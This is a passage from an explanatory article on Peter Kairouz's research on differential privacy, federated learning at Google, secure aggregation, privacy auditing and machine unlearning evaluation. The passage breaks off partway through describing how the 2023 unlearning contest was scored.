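# Peter Kairouz on privacy, federated learning and the limits of machine unlearning

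## Who Peter Kairouz is and what differential privacy guarantees

Peter Kairouz is a research scientist at Google who studies how to train machine-learning models on personal data without exposing the people behind it. Much of his work concerns differential privacy (DP) and federated learning. DP is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of a computation. Federated learning has phones and other devices compute updates to a shared model from the data they hold, so nobody has to collect the raw data. He has also worked on machine unlearning, methods that aim to remove the effect of chosen training data from a trained model or to stop chosen content from appearing in its outputs. He co-organized the first unlearning competition, at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which he wrote with 36 co-authors,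 warns against relying on such methods in generative AI. Nearly all of this is joint work, some of it by very large groups.

Kairouz earned an engineering degree at the American University of Beirut in 2010, then went to the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. According to his CV, he moved from optical and wireless communication to data privacy in January 2013. He finished his PhD in May 2016 under Pramod Viswanath and Sewoong Oh, held a research fellowship at Stanford for nearly two years, and joined Google in the summer of 2018. He still works there; Google Research's *Peter Kairouz* page lists him as a Research Scientist and includes a 2026 paper among his publications.

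### The definition

Before differential privacy (DP), organizations usually protected a dataset by removing names or blurring values, and outsiders repeatedly undid the protection. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, recall that the *New York Times* identified people in search logs released by AOL, and that two researchers did the same with Netflix's film ratings. These older methods treated privacy as a property of the released data, but Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025) point out in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* that DP, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, makes it a property of the algorithm that produces the release. The algorithm must use randomness, usually by adding noise.

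Call two datasets neighbors if they differ in one person's record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbors D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities. At ε = 0.1, swapping one person's record can make an output at most about 10.5% more likely; at ε = ln 3, about 1.1, it can make the output up to three times as likely. Delta allows for outcomes that break this limit, and it has to be tiny. Sarwate and colleagues explain that an algorithm that publishes one of n records at random has δ = 1/n, yet exposes somebody completely every time. In practice, people therefore choose a delta far below 1/n.

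The guarantee holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who already has every other record. But it limits only the effect of including one person's record in the data. A differentially private medical study can still establish that a habit causes a disease, and so reveal something about everyone who has the habit, including people who never took part.

### Privacy as an attacker's error rates

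A ratio of probabilities is hard to picture as protection. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, a paper they presented at the ICML conference in 2015, worked from a more concrete reading. An attacker sees the output and has to guess whether a certain person's data went into it. The attacker can go wrong by answering "used" when the data were not used (a false positive) or "not used" when they were (a false negative). Write FPR and FNR for the rates of these two errors. An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every attacker, for every pair of neighboring datasets, faces both of these limits:

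FPR + e^ε × FNR ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε × FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ

The short proof applies the definition of DP to the outputs that lead the attacker to answer "not used". These occur with probability 1 − FPR when the person's data are absent and FNR when they are present, so 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR + δ. Rearranging this gives the upper inequality, and exchanging the two datasets gives the lower one. Wasserman and Zhou, in *A statistical framework for differential privacy* (2008), had already shown that DP implies these limits when δ = 0. Kairouz and colleagues credit them, extend the result to any δ, and prove the converse, so the limits on the error rates are equivalent to the definition of DP.

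With δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, the two error rates cannot both be below 25%. An attacker who balances the two kinds of mistake will therefore be wrong at least 25% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. An attacker who holds false positives to 5% will miss at least 85% of the people whose data were used. Researchers can also use the inequalities to estimate epsilon from the success of a real attack.

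### What repeated use costs

Most applications use a dataset more than once. Training a model, for example, queries the same data thousands of times, and each query leaks a little information, so the privacy guarantee weakens. This is called composition. Under the simplest composition rule, the parameters add, so k uses that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together at worst (kε, kδ)-differentially private.

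Adding the ε values gives a valid but overly pessimistic bound on privacy loss. Suppose a mechanism answers a yes/no question about one person and is right three times in four, which corresponds to ε = ln 3. For two runs, addition gives ε = ln 9, which would allow an attacker's error rate to be as low as 10%. But an attacker who keeps the false positive and false negative rates equal is still wrong 25% of the time, the same as after one run. If the answers disagree, they cancel and the attacker has to guess; if they agree, both are wrong one time in sixteen overall. The second run does sometimes let the attacker be more certain, because two matching answers are right with odds of nine to one. No single pair (ε, δ) captures both the unchanged error rate and this occasional extra certainty.

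The composition theorem therefore describes the result of k uses by several pairs that all hold at once. For every whole number i from 0 to k/2, the combination is ((k − 2i)ε, 1 − (1 − δ)^k × (1 − δ_i))-differentially private, where

δ_i = Σ C(k, ℓ) × (e^((k−ℓ)ε) − e^((k−2i+ℓ)ε)) / (1 + e^ε)^k, summed over ℓ from 0 to i − 1.

In the two-run case this yields (ln 9, 0) and (0, 1/2), and the second pair restores the 25% floor. The theorem covers an adaptive attacker, who chooses each new query and pair of datasets after seeing the earlier answers. Training requires this generality because each step depends on the ones before it.

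Because the exact formula is awkward to use, Kairouz and colleagues also derived a simpler bound, which improves on one published by Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan in 2010. Both bounds allow a small extra delta, the slack s, to get a much smaller epsilon. The table compares the two for 100 uses at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, with s = 0.00001.

| Rule | Total epsilon | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition (no slack) | kε | 10 |
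| 2010 bound | kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/s)) | about 5.85 |
| Simplified bound | kε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/s)) | about 5.30 |
| Exact theorem | computed numerically | about 4.31 |

Most of the reduction comes from allowing any slack at all. The total loss reaches 10 only if all 100 outputs point the same way, which happens about once in 10^28 tries even with a mechanism that leaks as much as its epsilon permits. Usually the leaks partly offset one another, so their sum grows more like the square root of the number of uses. The further drop from 5.85 to 5.30 is much smaller, and in this example it comes entirely from the term before the square root, which falls from 1.05 to 0.50.

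The result is exact because a single four-outcome mechanism is the worst case. When the person's data are present, the outcomes have probabilities δ, (1 − δ)e^ε/(1 + e^ε), (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) and 0; when the data are absent, the same probabilities apply in reverse order. The two outer outcomes reveal whether the data are present, while the two middle ones make one answer more likely without settling it. An attacker can achieve every combination of error rates that (ε, δ)-DP permits against this mechanism. A theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1953 then implies that, for any given pair of neighbors, the output of every other (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism can be produced by processing this one's output, without looking at the data again. Such processing cannot help an attacker, so k copies of the four-outcome mechanism leak at least as much as any k mechanisms with the same guarantee.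 Calculating what the copies leak therefore gives a bound that the copies themselves attain, and improving it requires knowing more about the mechanisms than their epsilon and delta. Kairouz and colleagues also show that the standard way of privatizing a count, adding noise from a two-sided geometric distribution, reaches the same limit when δ = 0.

The theorem left open the case where uses have different privacy levels, for which the paper gave only an upper bound. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015) found the exact answer in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*. They also showed that computing it is #P-complete, which almost certainly rules out a fast exact method, and gave a fast approximation.

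Dong and colleagues, who call the work of Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath "a direct inspiration", went further and replaced pairs of numbers with the whole curve of error rates an attacker can achieve. They proved that after many uses this curve approaches the one for distinguishing two bell curves a fixed distance apart. In the 100-use example, the pair (4.31, 0.00001) alone would allow an attacker to push both error rates down to about 1.3%, whereas the full set of pairs keeps both at about 31% for an attacker who balances the two. Judging a system by its headline epsilon may therefore greatly underrate its protection against ordinary attackers, though that figure remains the right one for rare, highly confident identifications.

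Current practice mostly relies on software that tracks the distribution of the privacy loss for the particular noise in use. Sarwate and colleagues describe several of these "accountants". The exact approach is still producing results. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) works out the composition of mechanisms that satisfy two or more DP guarantees at once.

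### When nobody holds the raw data

In central DP, a trusted party holds everyone's raw data and adds the noise, as in the 2020 US census. Local DP removes the need for a trusted party because each person, or their device, randomizes the data before sending it. Each report must satisfy the definition of DP by itself, for any two values the person might hold.

The idea is older than DP. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response for surveys on sensitive subjects. Slides by Oh on *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* illustrate it with a question about illegal drugs. Chance decides whether a respondent says yes or answers truthfully, so a "yes" does not prove that the true answer is yes. A "no" is still certain to be true, so this version does not satisfy local DP with a finite epsilon and δ = 0, which requires both answers to be deniable.

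In *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*, Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2014) asked which way of randomizing an answer preserves the most useful information at a given epsilon. They proved that, for a broad class of measures of usefulness, including mutual information, some best mechanism is always what they call a staircase mechanism. In such a mechanism, the probability of any given report takes at most two values across the possible true answers, and one is e^ε times the other, the largest ratio that epsilon allows. Each report thus divides the true answers into those that make it more likely and those that make it less likely. The best mechanism also never needs more possible reports than there are possible answers.

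With k possible answers, there are 2^k ways to form the groups, so finding the best mix requires solving a linear program with 2^k variables. That is 16 variables for four answers and more than a million for twenty. Two simple members of the family make this search unnecessary at the extremes.

The binary mechanism suits strong privacy, meaning a small epsilon. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of two distributions a population follows. Each person sends one bit naming the distribution under which their own answer is likelier, and the bit is correct with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε). No mechanism does better when epsilon is below a threshold that depends on the two distributions. Randomized response, in its multiple-choice form, suits weak privacy. With k possible answers, it reports the true one with probability e^ε/(k − 1 + e^ε) and each of the others with probability 1/(k − 1 + e^ε).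 When epsilon is above another threshold, it is the best choice for the same task if usefulness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can separate two distributions.

If a survey offers four ways of getting to work (car, bus, bicycle, on foot) and ε = ln 3, randomized response reports the truth half the time and each other answer one time in six. The analyst can correct for this distortion across the group, though not for any individual. If 30% of the reports say "car", the estimated true share is 3 × 0.30 − 0.5, or 40%. If the analyst only wants to know whether people use motor transport, a randomized-response report falls in the correct category (motorized or not) two times in three. A binary report, which omits the detail this analyst doesn't need, is right three times in four at the same epsilon. However, the binary report requires someone to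 know the question beforehand, which randomized response does not.

In simulations with 100 randomly drawn pairs of distributions over six answers, Kairouz and colleagues found cases where randomized response achieved only 10% of the best possible divergence at small epsilon, and cases where the binary mechanism achieved 25% at large epsilon. Using the better of the two always gave at least 70%, or at least 55% with twelve answers. In his doctoral thesis, Kairouz reported the same staircase structure in all three of the privacy settings he studied. Theorists still build on this structure. *Extremal Mechanisms* dealt with a finite list of answers, and *On the role of symmetry for staircase mechanisms in local differential privacy* (2026) studies continuous data.

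Even the best local mechanism loses a lot of accuracy when privacy is strong. Kairouz and colleagues showed that, for telling two distributions apart at small epsilon, n local reports are only about as useful as ε²n unprotected ones, so reports from 10,000 people at ε = 0.1 are about as useful as 100 unprotected reports. The central model is much more accurate for a simple count. A trusted server that counts the yeses among 10,000 people at ε = 0.1 can add noise with a standard deviation of about 14. If the respondents randomize their own answers at the same epsilon, the standard deviation of the estimated count is about 1,000.

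## Training on users' data without collecting it

In much of his work at Google, Kairouz seeks a compromise between local and central differential privacy. In this approach, phones do part of the work, cryptography hides what they send, and the noise goes into the total instead of each report.

### One round of federated averaging

Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" (FL) in 2016, together with an algorithm called federated averaging. Google uses FL for small models such as the one that suggests the next word in Gboard, its Android keyboard. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

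1. The server picks some of the phones that are idle, plugged in and on free Wi-Fi.
2. These phones download the current model and a training program.
3. Each phone trains the model on its own data for several steps and works out how far the weights have moved. This difference is its update.
4. The server averages the updates, ignoring phones that are too slow.
5. The server adds the average to the model, and the next round begins.

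If the current weights are θ and phone i changes them to θ_i, the phone's update is Δ_i = θ_i − θ. In the simplest version, with m phones, the new weights are θ + (Δ_1 + … + Δ_m)/m.

The method is practical because each phone takes several training steps before the models are averaged. Ordinary training often takes 100,000 steps or more, and a round trip to thousands of phones can take minutes, so averaging after every step could make training take months. McMahan and colleagues instead trained moderate-sized models in fewer than 1,000 rounds of averaging. But if phones train alone for too long, their models diverge, and the average may be worse than any of them.

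### The 2019 survey

*Advances and Open Problems* grew out of a two-day workshop Google hosted in Seattle in June 2019. Kairouz and McMahan conceived and edited the paper, which had co-authors from 25 institutions and appeared in a journal in 2021. It defined FL as several parties solving a machine-learning problem together under a central coordinator. Each party keeps its raw data local and sends only "focused updates intended for immediate aggregation".

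The definition deliberately covered more than phones, because hospitals and banks had also become interested in training models together. Avent and colleagues called training on phones "cross-device" and training between institutions "cross-silo". A cross-silo project typically has 2 to 100 participants, which are nearly always online and can store information from one round to the next. A cross-device project may draw on a million to ten billion devices, of which only a fraction are available at once. A given phone will probably take part only once, and at least 5% of the phones in a round are expected to drop out.

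Many of the survey's open problems follow from these conditions. People type differently, so the data differ from phone to phone, and averaging works less well. Phones that are rarely charged overnight may hardly ever contribute, which can bias the model against their owners. Malicious participants can send false updates to corrupt the model. Another open problem is how to protect users from the server itself, since an update can reveal something about them even if the raw data stay on the phone.

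### Adding up updates without seeing them

Federated averaging needs only the sum of the updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server this sum and nothing else about the individual updates. Each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 3, 5 and 4, and do their arithmetic modulo 100, so that 99 is followed by 0. A and B share the mask 62, A and C share 17, and B and C share 88. A sends 3 + 62 + 17 = 82. B sends 5 − 62 + 88 = 31. C sends 4 − 17 − 88 = −101, which wraps around to 99. Each message alone looks like a random number, but the three add up to 212, which wraps around to 12, the correct total.

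If a phone loses its connection midway, its masks no longer cancel. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) solves this by having each phone split its secrets among the others, so that a majority can help the server remove the leftover masks. A dishonest server could abuse this by pretending that a phone had disconnected and then unmasking the update it had received. Each phone therefore adds one more mask of its own. The other phones will help remove either this mask or the shared ones, but never both. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the protocol can lose a third of the phones and still work, and it less than doubles the amount of data sent.

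### Why the noise has to be a whole number

The sum can still reveal information about one person, for instance if only that person types a certain phrase. Distributed DP deals with this by having each phone add a little noise before masking its update. If 10,000 phones each add noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 100. Under local DP, each phone would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 100 to its own report, and the noise in the total would have a standard deviation of 10,000.

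Secure aggregation complicates this because it works only with whole numbers. A mask hides a value completely when every possible result is equally likely, which is easy to arrange for the whole numbers from 0 to 99 but impossible for all real numbers. Model updates are decimals, so phones have to round them. Adding ordinary Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and then rounding would undermine the privacy proof, because adding up rounded numbers gives a different result from rounding their sum and may reveal more.

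Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, therefore have phones round first and then add noise that is itself a whole number. Each phone:

- shrinks its update if it exceeds a fixed length, so that nobody can have too much influence;
- scales and randomly rotates it, which spreads large values evenly over all the coordinates;
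- rounds each coordinate at random, so that 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 otherwise;
- adds noise from the discrete Gaussian distribution, in which the whole number x has a probability proportional to e^(−x²/2σ²).

The main mathematical difficulty was that the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not itself a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke proved that the sum is extremely close to one. If each has a variance of 3, the probability of any outcome differs by at most about one part in a trillion. In their experiments, 16 bits per coordinate were enough to nearly match the accuracy of central DP.

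Google used the method in smart text selection, the Android feature that guesses how much text a user wants to select, but the formal guarantee was very weak. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, put epsilon "in the hundreds", and even an epsilon of 100 places practically no restriction on an attacker's error rates. They also found that the noise cut memorization by more than half in tests. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, which Kairouz co-edited, acknowledge that the noise was too small for a meaningful formal guarantee. More noise would have damaged the model, and Google could not use random sampling, the standard way to get the same guarantee with less noise.

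### Private training without random sampling

The usual private training algorithm, DP-SGD, adds fresh noise at every step and gets much of its accuracy from sampling. If a step uses a random k of n people, any one person is probably absent, so the noise can shrink to roughly k/n of its original size. With 6,500 phones out of 13 million, the noise would be about 2,000 times smaller.

The calculation requires every phone to have the same chance of selection at every step. A server cannot ensure this because phones' availability depends on their owners' habits. Far more phones are available at night, and some are almost never available. Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) avoided the problem in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* with DP-FTRL, an algorithm whose privacy guarantee holds whatever order the data arrive in.

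DP-FTRL exploits the fact that the current model depends on the sum of all updates so far. With DP-SGD, this running sum collects one portion of noise per step. DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the sums of certain blocks of updates and combines as few blocks as possible. With eight steps, the blocks form a tree: eight single updates, four pairs, two groups of four, and the total. The sum of the first seven updates is then

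(updates 1 to 4) + (updates 5 and 6) + (update 7),

which has three noisy terms instead of seven. The number of terms equals the number of ones when the step is written in binary, and 7 is 111. The noise in successive models is correlated because they share blocks.

However, each update enters several blocks, at most four in this example, so every block needs more noise. At equal privacy, the noise in each block has four times the variance that DP-SGD without sampling would add per step. If that per-step variance is one unit, the sum of the first seven updates, which uses three blocks, has 12 units, compared with 7 for DP-SGD. The tree therefore does more harm than good with eight steps, but it helps in longer runs. With 1,024 steps, each update enters 11 blocks and no running sum needs more than ten, so the variance is at most 110 units, while DP-SGD accumulates about 1,000.

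In the experiments, DP-FTRL was more accurate than DP-SGD with ideal sampling when epsilon was moderate to large, and with modestly more computation it could match DP-SGD at smaller values. However, the version published at ICML 2021 contained a mistake in the privacy calculation for one variant, which did not account for the fact that a person who takes part repeatedly can contribute to the same block more than once. After the correction, DP-FTRL was still more accurate in long training runs, but epsilon had to be larger than first reported.

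### The guarantees in Gboard

The privacy guarantee weakens when the same phone takes part in training repeatedly, so Google's engineers had to limit how often each phone did. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Kairouz co-wrote, describes a timer on each phone that kept it from taking part again for two to six days. The engineers used about 6,500 phones per round, because the same relative amount of noise hides each phone's contribution better in a larger group. They also trained the models on public web text first, which saved about 1,000 rounds.

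In five European languages or regional variants, users picked the suggested word 3% to 8% more often with the private models than with the older, non-neural ones. In US English, where the private model replaced a neural network trained without DP, they picked it 0.4% less often.

Xu and Zhang (2024) report in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* that Google had launched more than thirty such models by February 2024. The models' epsilons range from 0.994 to 13.69, with delta at 10^−10. An attacker who guesses whether a phone's data went into a model, with equal false positive and false negative rates, will be wrong at least about 27% of the time if epsilon is 0.994. If epsilon is 13.69, the minimum error rate is about one in a million, so the guarantee hardly restricts the attacker.

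These floors come from epsilon and delta alone. Google also publishes a figure called ρ, from a variant known as zero-concentrated DP. For the Gaussian noise used here, ρ determines the whole curve of possible error rates, which gives much higher floors:

| Next-word model | Epsilon | ρ | Floor from epsilon | Floor from ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Brazil | 0.994 | 0.0144 | 27% | 47% |
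| Spanish, Spain (2023) | 5.37 | 0.35 | 0.5% | 34% |
| Spanish, Spain (2022) | 8.9 | 0.81 | 0.01% | 26% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 13.69 | 1.86 | 0.0001% | 17% |

As in the earlier example of 100 uses, epsilon alone makes the protection against ordinary attackers look much weaker than it is. Both floors are worst-case bounds, not measurements of what the models actually leak. Xu and Zhang mention research on privacy audits suggesting that such models may be more private than their guarantees imply.

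The same method gives weaker protection to people who speak a less common language, because fewer devices can take part in training. The two Portuguese models show the difference. Brazil had an estimated 16.6 million eligible devices, so Google could use more than 12,000 per round and let each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Portugal had about 830,000, and some took part as many as eight times in 530 rounds. Brazil's model also used a newer version of DP-FTRL with better-chosen correlations.

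### What users had to take on trust

These guarantees protect users from people who see the finished model. They assume that Google's server adds the noise honestly and does not misuse the updates before adding it. The updates can reveal what a user typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the next-word model used in Gboard and recovered a user's words with high accuracy, often in the right order. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent the attack.

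Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates that such an attack needs. But it was notably slower with thousands of phones per round, and Xu and colleagues used it for only two of their models, those for US English and European Spanish. For the others, users had to trust the server to combine the updates and discard them.

Even secure aggregation assumes that the server follows the protocol. A malicious operator could fill a round with fake phones, then subtract their known updates from the sum to recover the one real user's update. Under distributed DP, the fake phones would also add no noise, so only the real user's own small share of noise would protect their update. *Federated Learning in Practice* calls defending against this an open problem.

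Phones also limit the size of the model. The Gboard models had between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters. Daly, Eichner and colleagues put the practical ceiling at 10 to 20 million, while large language models can have hundreds of billions.

### A new definition of federated learning

*Federated Learning in Practice*, revised in 2025, redefines FL in response. The 2019 definition required raw data to stay on the device. The new one depends on whether people control their data, which programs may use them and how far the results are anonymized. It rests on four principles: users can see and control how their data are used, each party gets as little information as possible, published results are anonymous, and outsiders can check that the other three are met.

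Data may now leave the phone, provided they are encrypted and only approved programs can read them. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), which Kairouz co-authored, proposed this design. It relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that isolates a computation and lets outsiders check which code is running. A phone encrypts its data and attaches a policy listing the programs that may process them. A key service, also running in a TEE, gives the decryption key only to those programs. The phone checks the key service's code before uploading anything, and anybody can inspect the source code.

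This answers several of the objections. If the approved program adds the noise, Google cannot secretly leave it out. Fake phones help an attacker much less, because the program adds the full amount of noise no matter who takes part, and differential privacy already accounts for an attacker who knows everyone else's data. Servers can do the heavy computation, so a phone's memory no longer limits the model's size.

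However, a flaw in the hardware could now expose what people typed, whereas previously the server received only updates. Daly, Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that bugs and side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use, could reveal private data. The new arrangement protects users much better against a company that breaks its promises, but perhaps less well against someone who can break the hardware's security.

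### What Google had deployed by 2026

Google first used the design for statistics. InfoQ (2025) reported in March that Gboard was using it to discover new words across more than 900 languages. Google then applied it to the Recorder app on its Pixel phones. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* explains that a language model inside a TEE answers questions about how people use the app's AI features, such as what topic they are discussing, and that only totals with DP noise come out.

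Model training followed. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026), which Kairouz did not co-author, describes a production system that trains Gboard models entirely in TEEs. Phones upload encrypted training data once, and the server then does all the training. The policy attached to the data contains the training program, so an auditor can read how the program adds the noise.

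Collecting the data first also improved privacy. The old system had to take phones as they became available. In one Japanese run, it used 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that appeared over 38 days. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Because the program controls when it uses each upload, it can space out repeated uses as widely as possible. For an English model, this cut the maximum number of times a device took part in 5,000 rounds from eight to three.

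In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, an English model trained this way performed about as well as the existing one. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. At the new value, an attacker who balances the two errors would be wrong at least about 37% of the time, up from about 29%. Random sampling could raise that minimum further, now that the server has all the data in one place. But sampling helps only if the uploads used in each round stay secret, and the operator can still see which encrypted uploads those are.

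The hardware remains a weak point. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) note that researchers regularly find new side-channel attacks on TEEs. Their system runs a new form of secure aggregation inside a TEE, and Google is introducing it to evaluate the safety features in Android's SafetyCore service. Phones send a single message instead of staying online for several exchanges, and individual data stay encrypted even if the hardware's protection fails. This added protection covers sums and similar statistics, whereas the Gboard training program has to decrypt people's data inside the TEE.

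Moving training to servers has not yet produced large models. By September 2026, the largest model that Daly, Xiao and colleagues had trained this way had 10 million parameters. They expect that much larger models may need TEEs with graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

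## Testing privacy and unlearning with attacks

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn. Kairouz has also worked on methods that define or measure privacy by how well particular attackers do.

### Training a network to hide one attribute

Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2017), in *Context-Aware Generative Adversarial Privacy*, set two neural networks against each other. A "privatizer" alters data before publication, and an "adversary" tries to infer a private attribute from the result. The design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake data and another tries to spot them. Write X for the original data, X̂ for the altered version, g for the privatizer and h for the adversary. Training looks for the solution to

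min over g, max over h, of −L(h, g), subject to E[d(X̂, X)] ≤ D,

where L is the adversary's average loss, d measures how much the data have changed, and D limits the distortion. Without that limit, the privatizer could simply publish noise.

Suppose an electricity company wants to publish which households use a lot of power during the day without revealing which have somebody at home. Half the households are heavy users, half have somebody at home, and the two answers match in 80% of cases. An attacker who assumes that heavy users are at home and the rest are out is right 80% of the time. A privatizer that can change 25% of the entries, without data on who is at home, can reduce the attacker's accuracy to 65%. With that data, it can change only entries that match, which reduces the accuracy to 55%. Changing 30% of the entries this way reduces it to 50%, which is no better than chance. Huang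 and colleagues derived the best possible strategies for simple models like this one and found that networks trained only on sample data matched them.

However, this protection depends on what the attacker knows. In the last version, the company changes an entry only if it matches the private answer. A neighbor who knows that a household is a heavy user, and sees it published as a light one, can be sure that somebody is at home. The protection also depends on the 80% figure being right for those households. DP's guarantee holds without such assumptions about the attacker or the data. Huang and colleagues gave up that generality because they thought guarding against the worst case reduced accuracy too much.

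### Estimating epsilon from an attack

Attacks can also test a system that already claims to be private. Researchers call an attempt to guess whether someone's data went into a model a membership inference attack. Since DP sets a floor under the error rates of such attacks, an auditor can run the calculation backwards and estimate epsilon from the errors:

ε̂ = max{ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR)}.

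If both error rates are 10% and delta is close to zero, the estimated epsilon is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If the system's designers had promised an epsilon of 1, this result, measured on enough models, would suggest a bug in the software or a mistake in the proof.

Measuring the error rates usually means training thousands of models, some with the person's data and some without, which is impractical in federated learning because training a single model can take weeks. *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) showed how to get a privacy estimate from the same training run that produces the model.

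The auditor adds fake participants, called canaries, to the training. Each canary picks a random direction and, whenever it takes part, sends the largest allowed update in that direction. In a model with millions of parameters, two random directions are almost always nearly at right angles. A canary's direction should therefore be nearly at right angles to the final model unless the canary's updates have affected the model.

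The auditor looks for traces of each canary by computing the cosine of the angle between its update and the final model. For a canary that never took part, the cosine follows a bell curve centered on zero with variance 1/d, where d is the number of parameters. Because this curve is known in advance, the auditor doesn't have to train a second model without the canaries. The auditor fits another bell curve to the cosines of the canaries that did take part, then estimates epsilon from how easily an attacker could tell the two curves apart. Andrew and colleagues proved that, for a single release with Gaussian noise, the estimate approaches the true epsilon as d grows.

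They tested the method on a next-word model with 4.1 million parameters, trained on Stack Overflow posts by 341,000 users who each took part once. Adding 1,000 canaries lowered the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

| Noise relative to the size limit on updates | Proven upper limit on epsilon | Estimate if the attacker sees every round | Estimate if the attacker sees only the final model |
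|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

This attack therefore extracts far less from the finished model than the formal guarantee allows. That may help explain why noise too weak for a meaningful guarantee still reduced memorization in Google's smart text selection. The estimates rose sharply when each canary took part in training two, four or eight times, which supports Google's practice of limiting how often a phone takes part.

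But these are only estimates, and one of them, 382, is higher than the proven maximum of 300. An estimate that is too low is more dangerous, because the failure of one attack does not rule out a better one. Andrew and colleagues found this problem in CANIFE, an earlier audit for federated learning. On a small image model, CANIFE's average estimate of epsilon was 0.88, but they used their own attack to show that it was at least about 1.82. Their estimate was 6.8 and the proven maximum was 34.5, so the true value could lie between 1.82 and 34.5. They compare trust in their measure to trust in the cryptographic function SHA-3, which people trust because years of attempts to break it have failed, and they invite other researchers to try to prove them wrong.

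Two auditing methods published later in 2023 improved the statistics for models trained on centrally held data. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, by Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, also avoids retraining and gives a lower bound on epsilon at a stated confidence level. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML*, by Pillutla, Kairouz and colleagues, reduces the number of models an auditor needs by planting several random canaries in each model's training data. An audit can show that a privacy claim is false if the lower bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, but it can't prove that the claim is true.

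### A definition of unlearning

The same mathematics can be used to test machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of certain training examples from a trained model. Those examples are called the forget set, and the remaining ones are the retain set. Retraining from scratch on the retain set certainly removes the forget set's influence, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. An unlearning method is meant to produce a model similar to the retrained one with much less computation.

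Let A be the training algorithm, D the full dataset, S the forget set and U the unlearning method. U is (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In other words, an attacker must find it hard to tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. The unlearned model does not have to get the forgotten examples wrong, since a model that never saw them would often get them right.

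This definition comes from *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023), for which Kairouz was one of two corresponding authors. The definition is weaker than DP because it covers one dataset and forget set instead of all possible ones. If the original training was differentially private for groups as large as the forget set, the model meets the definition without any unlearning.

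Exact unlearning, with ε = δ = 0, is possible without retraining everything. A developer can split the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their predictions, then retrain only the models that were trained on deleted examples. But this can reduce accuracy, and it saves little computation if the deleted examples are spread across all the parts. Most research therefore pursues approximate methods, usually without a proven ε.

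### How the 2023 contest scored forgetting

Researchers had been testing unlearning methods in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. In *Announcing the first Machine Unlearning Challenge* (2023), Google Research gave this as a reason for holding a contest with a common test. The contest ran on the website Kaggle from September to November 2023 and drew 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, 2024).

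The contest imagined that some people had asked a company to delete their photos after it had used them to train an age predictor. The model sorted faces into ten age groups, and the forget set made up about 2% of the training data. Contestants submitted code without seeing the photos, the models or the details of the attacks. Their code had to finish 512 runs in eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run, which was roughly 20% of the time needed for retraining. The scoring went as follows:

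1. Run the submitted method 512 times with different random seeds, always starting from the same original model. Compare the results with 512 models trained from scratch on the retain set.
2. Show a forgotten photo to all 1,024 models and record how confident each one is in the correct age group.
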